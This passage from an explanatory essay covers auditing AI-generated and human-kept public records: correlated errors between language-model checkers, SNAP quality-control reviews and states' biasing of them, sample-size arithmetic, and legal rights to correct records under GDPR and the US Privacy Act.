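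Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because their errors can still be strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance to (1 + 2*r*)/3 of a single forecaster's. That is 85% at the models' average correlation of 0.77, and 47% at 0.2, which is within the typical human range.

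A model checking a record against the transcript can look for the passage that supports each sentence, whereas a model making a forecast or answering a legal question doesn't have the answer in front of it. The checker's errors may therefore overlap less with the writer's. But the overlap is probably large for omissions, which the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested detected little better than chance. Two such checkers would leave most omissions in place even if their misses were independent.

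An office can measure the overlap in errors before it buys a checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. It counts the pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, then compares that count with the number expected from the other models' answers. Nearly every model gives the same wrong answer to some questions, and the comparison shows whether two particular models share more mistakes than those questions would explain. For a simpler test, an office could run both checks on 200 summaries containing known errors and count the errors that neither finds.

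### Pairing checks that miss different errors

Two checks that each miss 40% of errors could in principle catch every error together, if each finds what the other misses. Two careful readings of the same summary are unlikely to do this, so a better pair would combine checks with different starting points.

| Check | Finds best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading over | Obvious slips | Omissions and plausible errors | A few minutes per record |
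| Double entry | Typing errors | Mistakes in the source, and shared misreadings | Typing everything again |
| Separate list of key facts | Omissions of listed facts | Anything not on the list | A second full reading |
| Source links | Fabrications and altered details | Omissions | Opening each link |
| Second model | Additions and alterations | Omissions, and errors both models make | False alarms |

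Source links and a separate list of key facts from the transcript work well together. A caseworker can use the links to check each sentence of the summary against the transcript, and the list to check that the summary includes the key facts. Pairing the links with a second model would help less, because both are best at finding false statements and weak at finding omissions. Double entry works very well for a date of birth but is nearly useless for a paragraph.

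Confidence routing, which sends only the records a model is unsure about to a person, saves money but leaves the model's confident mistakes unchecked. It is safer to check fewer facts about every person than to check fewer people. A benefits office could have every claimant's income entered twice and job titles entered only once.

None of these checks can show that a model describes one group of people more harshly than another. That requires matched-pair testing. Axon's product manager said the company had tested Draft One this way by changing the race mentioned in transcripts, and had found no statistically significant differences between the drafts.

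## Sample audits and corrections by the people recorded

A source link or a second typist can show that a record doesn't match a payslip or transcript, but not that the payslip left out a second job. Finding that kind of error requires investigating the case again, which costs too much to do for every record. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance programme, reinvestigates a random sample of cases.

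SNAP paid $95.8 billion in benefits to 42.4 million people in the 2025 fiscal year (Corinth, 2026, *Paying for Payment Errors*). State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they get, and the federal government has so far paid for the benefits.

### How SNAP reinvestigates a case

Suppose Luis Vega, a warehouse worker, gets $400 a month in benefits. When he applied, he sent in his warehouse payslips but left out a weekend job because he thought the form asked only about his main employer. His caseworker copied the payslips correctly. With both jobs counted, he should get $300, but anyone who rereads his file will conclude that $400 is right.

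The US Department of Agriculture's proposed rule *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) describes how the programme could find this error. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households on SNAP. If the sample includes Vega, a state reviewer reads his file, interviews him (normally in person), searches databases, and gathers evidence from sources such as employers, banks and neighbours. The reviewer then works out what Vega should have received in the sampled month.

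If the difference is more than the tolerance, $58 in 2026, the reviewer also recalculates the benefit as of the last time the agency approved it. The smaller of the two differences counts as the error. Vega already had the weekend job when he applied, so both differences are $100. The finding then goes to the office that recovers overpayments. If the state had underpaid him, the finding would go to the office that pays the shortfall.

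Federal reviewers independently re-examine, on average, about a third of the cases a state has reviewed, according to *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026). The department uses the results to adjust the state's figures. In 2023 the states reviewed 45,467 cases out of 22.2 million households, or about one in 490. Bauer and Schanzenbach put the cost at about $100 million a year, which is roughly $2,200 per case.

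To get the payment error rate, the department adds up the overpayments and underpayments and divides the sum by the total benefits paid. Suppose three households should each get $300, but one gets $400, another gets $200 and the third gets $300. The errors come to $200 and the payments to $900, so the rate is 22%, even though the state spent the right total.

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined. When USDA (2025) published the previous year's figure of 10.93%, it pointed out that the rate does not measure fraud. The rate includes honest mistakes like Vega's as well as caseworkers' errors.

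States also sample cases they have refused, suspended or closed, and check whether the decision and the notice to the household were correct. These checks can find wrongly refused households, but such errors count toward a separate error rate.

### How states made their errors disappear

In 2013 SNAP's national error rate was 3.2%, and the USDA called the programme's accuracy a historic high. Two years later, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the eight states it had audited were using consultants, committees or both to shrink the errors their reviewers found.

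In one case, a reviewer found an overpayment of $164. A consultant suggested averaging the family's child support over a longer period than usual and asking the family about childcare costs it had never reported. After following this advice, the state put the error at $84.

The family may really have had childcare costs, so the new figure could have been fairer to them. But the state gave this extra attention only to cases that already looked wrong. Suppose reviewers find errors in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a second review clears 30 of them. A second review of the other 900 might have found 30 new errors. Without that review, the state reports errors in 7% of cases instead of 10%, even though every correction was defensible.

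Seven of the eight states had hired a consultant at state level, and their reported error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before the hire to the year after. Wisconsin's went from 7.38% to 1.11%. The department objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. Some of the fall may have been luck, since a state is most likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year. But luck doesn't explain what was in the files. In one, state staff had written that the reviewer "tried to eliminate the error".

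The department's Food and Nutrition Service then examined all 53 state agencies that run SNAP, including those of the District of Columbia and two territories. It could validate the 2015 results of only 11 and published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. An internal briefing, FNS's *SNAP QC Update*, concluded that the process had "unacceptable bias". Between 2017 and 2021, the Justice Department settled with eight states over allegations that they had biased their reviews.

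The federal re-review should have caught this much earlier, but its reviewers worked from case files that the states supplied, and more than half of the states had not disclosed complete case information. In the previous ten years, the service had fully examined the review process in only three of the eight audited states.

Eight states reported error rates of 1.16% or lower in 2014, and seven of them had been clients of the same consultancy, according to Agri-Pulse, a farming news outlet. The department later found problems in all eight. If one branch reports almost no errors, an office might do well to audit that branch first.

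### Rewards for accuracy and for concealment

The inspector general blamed a conflict of interest. States risked a penalty for reporting their errors honestly and could win a bonus by hiding them. Four of the audited states received more than $15 million in bonuses soon after hiring consultants. One state's SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money." A National Academy panel had warned about this conflict in 1987.

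Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, but a 2025 law puts far more money at stake. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their error rate is too high.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or higher | 15% |

California's households received $12.6 billion in benefits in 2025, so each step up this table would cost the state about $630 million a year.

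A state can lower its error rate by recording incomes more accurately across its whole caseload, but changing the audit results takes much less work. One state in the inspector general's report sent 53 cases with errors to a committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them. The state's reported rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%. A drop of half a percentage point could now save a state hundreds of millions of dollars.

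A state that actually reduces its errors may also go unrewarded, because the samples are small. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle bands. A state could reduce its real error rate from 8.5% to 7.5% and still be placed in a higher band by chance. The older penalties, which remain in force, allow for this by using the lower end of the interval over two consecutive years.

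The formula can reward states for making errors. If the state pays Vega $358 instead of the $300 he is due, the $58 difference is within the tolerance and doesn't count as an error. The extra money still increases total payments, so the state's error rate falls slightly. Corinth shows that a small overpayment therefore helps a state more than paying the right amount. States with rates of 13.33% or higher also get a temporary exemption, so for a year or two a state just below that line could save money by making more mistakes.

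The most serious gap is that the payment error rate does not include wrongful refusals of eligible families. The separate check on refusals would count them, but the new law does not use that check. CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* reports that lawmakers in 35 states responded to the law's SNAP changes by introducing roughly 100 bills in 2026, many of which could make it harder for eligible families to get help. Bills in nine states would require citizens to document their citizenship or have it checked through SAVE, the system that wrongly flagged naturalised voters in Texas.

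It's less clear whether the new incentive has already pushed people out of SNAP. The number of households on the program fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, but Corinth found no link between the size of a state's drop and the strength of its incentive to cut errors. The same law tightened work requirements, which could explain part of the fall. Corinth also notes that a state can lower its error rate by enrolling people whose cases are easy to verify. Eligible families with irregular pay or complicated households are therefore most at risk of being left out.

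The cost-sharing rule may still change. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, urges Congress to reject a delay, arguing that high-error states should not keep passing the cost of their errors to federal taxpayers. That argument is reasonable if the error rate measures accuracy, but the events of 2015 show how quickly a rate can stop doing so when money depends on it. As a remedy, the inspector general proposed that the federal government or an independent third party do all the reviews. The 2023 proposal would let states keep doing the reviews, but their reviewers could no longer report to the managers whose decisions they check.

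*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked the state for evidence that its tool works, including on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The existing audit could provide some of that evidence because reviewers draw cases at random, whether or not the tool has flagged them, and so can find errors it missed. The state would have to look at the sample of refusals to find out whether the tool leads caseworkers to turn away eligible people.

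### Reviews that reread the file

Most offices' quality reviews are cheaper than SNAP's because the reviewer rereads the file and gathers no new evidence. The Home Office specialists who sampled asylum summaries, for instance, assessed them without interviewing the claimants again. A reviewer who rereads the file can catch a summary that contradicts its transcript, but would miss Vega's weekend job.

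Rereading can also fail to fix errors that are visible in the file. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from American veterans who have been refused benefits such as disability pay. For more than a decade, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

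The board's accuracy scores were high, yet the court regularly found fault with decisions that veterans appealed. This mismatch alone proves little, because veterans tend to appeal decisions that look wrong. Selecting cases for review at random allowed a better test, because reviewed and unreviewed cases were otherwise alike. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have overturned fewer of them.

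Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues made this comparison in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases, and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Their colleague David Ames used to run the board's review office, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System*.

The likely reason is that the same team corrected errors and produced the accuracy score, so every error it reported made the board look worse. A team in that position can report high accuracy by objecting to very few drafts, but it will then change very few outcomes. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was probably "by design", since meeting the accuracy target worked against correcting mistakes.

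SNAP's reviewers gathered new evidence and the board's did not, but both groups were under pressure to find few errors. An office can reduce this pressure by having one team correct records and another, with a different manager, estimate how many are wrong. It can also compare its internal score with results it doesn't control, such as court rulings, as the four researchers did.

### How many records to sample

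Even an honest and thorough audit can miss a rare error entirely. Suppose a model invents a criminal conviction in one of every 1,000 summaries. The chance that a randomly chosen summary is free of this error is 0.999, so the chance that *n* of them are all free of it is 0.999^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented conviction, the office needs 0.999^*n* to be no more than 0.05:

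*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,995 (rounded up)

The required sample size is approximately 3 divided by the error rate, or 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 records. As with the asylum summaries, the total number of records in a large office hardly affects this figure.

If auditors notice only 60% of the invented convictions, the office has to plan as if the error were that much rarer.

| The error affects | Records needed if auditors notice every case | If they notice 60% |
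|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 498 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 49,928 |

The Home Office's specialists examined 203 asylum summaries. A sample of that size has only an 18% chance of including an error that affects one summary in 1,000. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of 2,995, which would cost $6.6 million at SNAP's cost of about $2,200 per case.

Finding an error once shows that it happens, but not how often. If auditors find three invented convictions in 3,000 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 4,800 to one in 340.

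The office can check far fewer records if it can guess where the errors are. Suppose they occur only in interviews held through an interpreter, which are 5% of the total. The error rate among those interviews is then one in 50, and a random sample of 149 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The guess may be wrong, so it would be sensible to also check a smaller random sample of everything else.

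### What the law lets people correct

People can find errors in their records that no sample would include, because they know their own case very well. Patients, for example, have found false diagnoses. But to get an error corrected, a person has to see the record and then have someone change it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version the UK kept after Brexit, give people the right to request a copy of the personal data a public body holds about them. The copy is usually free, and the body normally has a month to reply. If the data are inaccurate, people can demand a correction. They can also ask the body to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks.

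The regulation also lets people have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own, if the gap matters for the purpose of the record. If an asylum claimant knew that a summary of his case existed, he could use this right to add a night in detention that it left out.

Judgements are harder to correct than facts. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled on an Irish trainee accountant's request to see his exam paper. It held that his answers were his personal data, but that he couldn't use the right of correction to change wrong ones afterwards, because they accurately recorded what he had known on the day. Similarly, a mother can ask a council to correct the date she stopped drinking, but she will struggle to remove a social worker's opinion that she was evasive. Records should therefore distinguish facts from opinions, but a model's summary can easily blur them.

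Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone it has sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person recorded asks, it must name those recipients. These rules are among the most useful for correcting downstream copies, but an office can follow them only if it has logged where it sent the data. They also don't require recipients to reconsider decisions based on the uncorrected data.

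The exceptions are broad. In Britain, the Home Office can withhold personal data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control, and police forces have similar exemptions for investigations.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 is narrower, giving people the right to see and amend only records that federal agencies file under their name or another identifier. If an agency refuses to amend a record, the person can ask for a review, sue, and add a statement of disagreement that the agency must include whenever it shares the disputed record. If the agency corrects the record, it must notify any outside recipients it has logged as receiving a copy.

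The act doesn't cover state agencies, which keep the SNAP case files. It generally protects only American citizens and permanent residents, so it would not have helped Rahinah Ibrahim, who was in the country on a student visa. Agencies can also exempt many law enforcement and security records, including watchlists. Courts have been reluctant to let people use the act to reopen an official's decision rather than correct a fact.

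Someone who can't get a record changed may still be able to appeal the decision that relied on it. A SNAP household, for instance, can ask for a hearing within 90 days. An appeal is a thorough check because it brings in a new decision-maker and often new evidence. But the judge's job is to decide the appeal, not to correct the file. If a woman wins despite a false note that she missed three appointments, the note may still be in her file when she next applies.

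### The Dutch duty to report errors

Under most of these rules, the person has to start the process. In the Netherlands, officials also have a duty to report suspected errors. Dutch municipalities keep the national population register, and other public bodies must generally use its data instead of asking people for the same facts again. A public body that has reasonable doubts about an entry must report them to the municipality, which then investigates and can mark the entry as under investigation to warn other users.

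Suppose the tax office writes to a man at his registered address, and the new tenant sends the letter back. Under the Dutch rule, the clerk has to report the problem to the municipality. Once the municipality corrects the register, other users can receive the new address too. If the clerk only changed the address in the tax office's own system, the register would still be wrong for everyone else.

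This is a good rule, and other countries could copy it for records that many offices share. But it works only when someone has a reason to doubt a record, and subtle errors rarely give them one. Reporting is also extra work that benefits other offices, so some clerks will probably not bother. And a duty to report to the keeper of a register does little for someone who has a false record in several police and customs systems.

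A criminal with a drug addiction kept giving the police the name of Ron Kowsoleea, a Dutchman of Surinamese descent. As a result, Kowsoleea had a record of 43 crimes he had not committed, according to Collin (2008), in *Man harassed by police for 13 years after identity theft*. Police once arrested him for reading a newspaper, and they searched his house in front of his two young children.

The police knew almost from the start that someone else was using Kowsoleea's identity, but over 13 years they never fully cleared his name. When the national ombudsman upheld his complaint in October 2008, three members of parliament asked ministers why nobody had corrected the entries after the mistake was discovered (Schinkelshoek, Van Haersma Buma and Heijnen, 2008). The government later objected that the ombudsman's inquiry was limited and relied mainly on Kowsoleea's own account. Because of this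 and the size of his compensation claim, it investigated the alleged identity fraud further.

Several systems held the false information. An officer who corrected one could reasonably think the job was done, while a customs officer looking at another would still see Kowsoleea listed as a criminal. The real offender also had a file as an unwanted foreigner, which listed Kowsoleea's name as an alias. This entry was accurate, because the man had used the name, so a search for inaccurate data would leave it in place and a search for Kowsoleea would still find it. The best remedy is probably a warning beside the alias that the name belongs to a victim of identity theft. The judge in Ibrahim's case likewise ordered that any correction appear in the same paragraph as the mistake.

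Kowsoleea's experience was extreme. Most Dutch victims of identity fraud lose tens or hundreds of euros, although sorting out the records can take a long time. EU rules on police data have improved since then. A 2016 directive requires a police force that corrects a record to tell the authority that supplied the wrong data and those that received it, and the recipients must correct their own copies. This would have helped Kowsoleea only if each force knew who had received its data.

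### People who cannot use these routes

To correct a record, a person has to know that it exists, get a copy, understand it, prove that it is wrong and keep asking until someone changes it. The Home Office doesn't specifically tell asylum claimants in Britain that it uses AI summaries, so they may not know that one exists, and many would need an interpreter to read it. A young child can't check a social worker's report, and an older person with dementia may not remember what was said at an assessment. Someone without a passport, a fixed address or paid leave will find it harder to produce evidence by a deadline.

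An error can make officials less likely to believe the person who reports it. If a man is wrongly described in a note as confused or as having a history of deception, an official may read his complaint as further proof. People also hesitate to challenge an office that decides whether they can keep their children or stay in the country.

An office that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore hear mostly from confident people with time and documents. Random audits can partly make up for this because they can include people who would never have complained. But SNAP's reviewers need the household's cooperation, and often can't complete a case because someone won't take part or no longer has the paperwork. Federal officials then have to estimate the error. An office could reduce this gap by paying for interpreters and home visits, and by reporting separately on the people its auditors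 could not reach.
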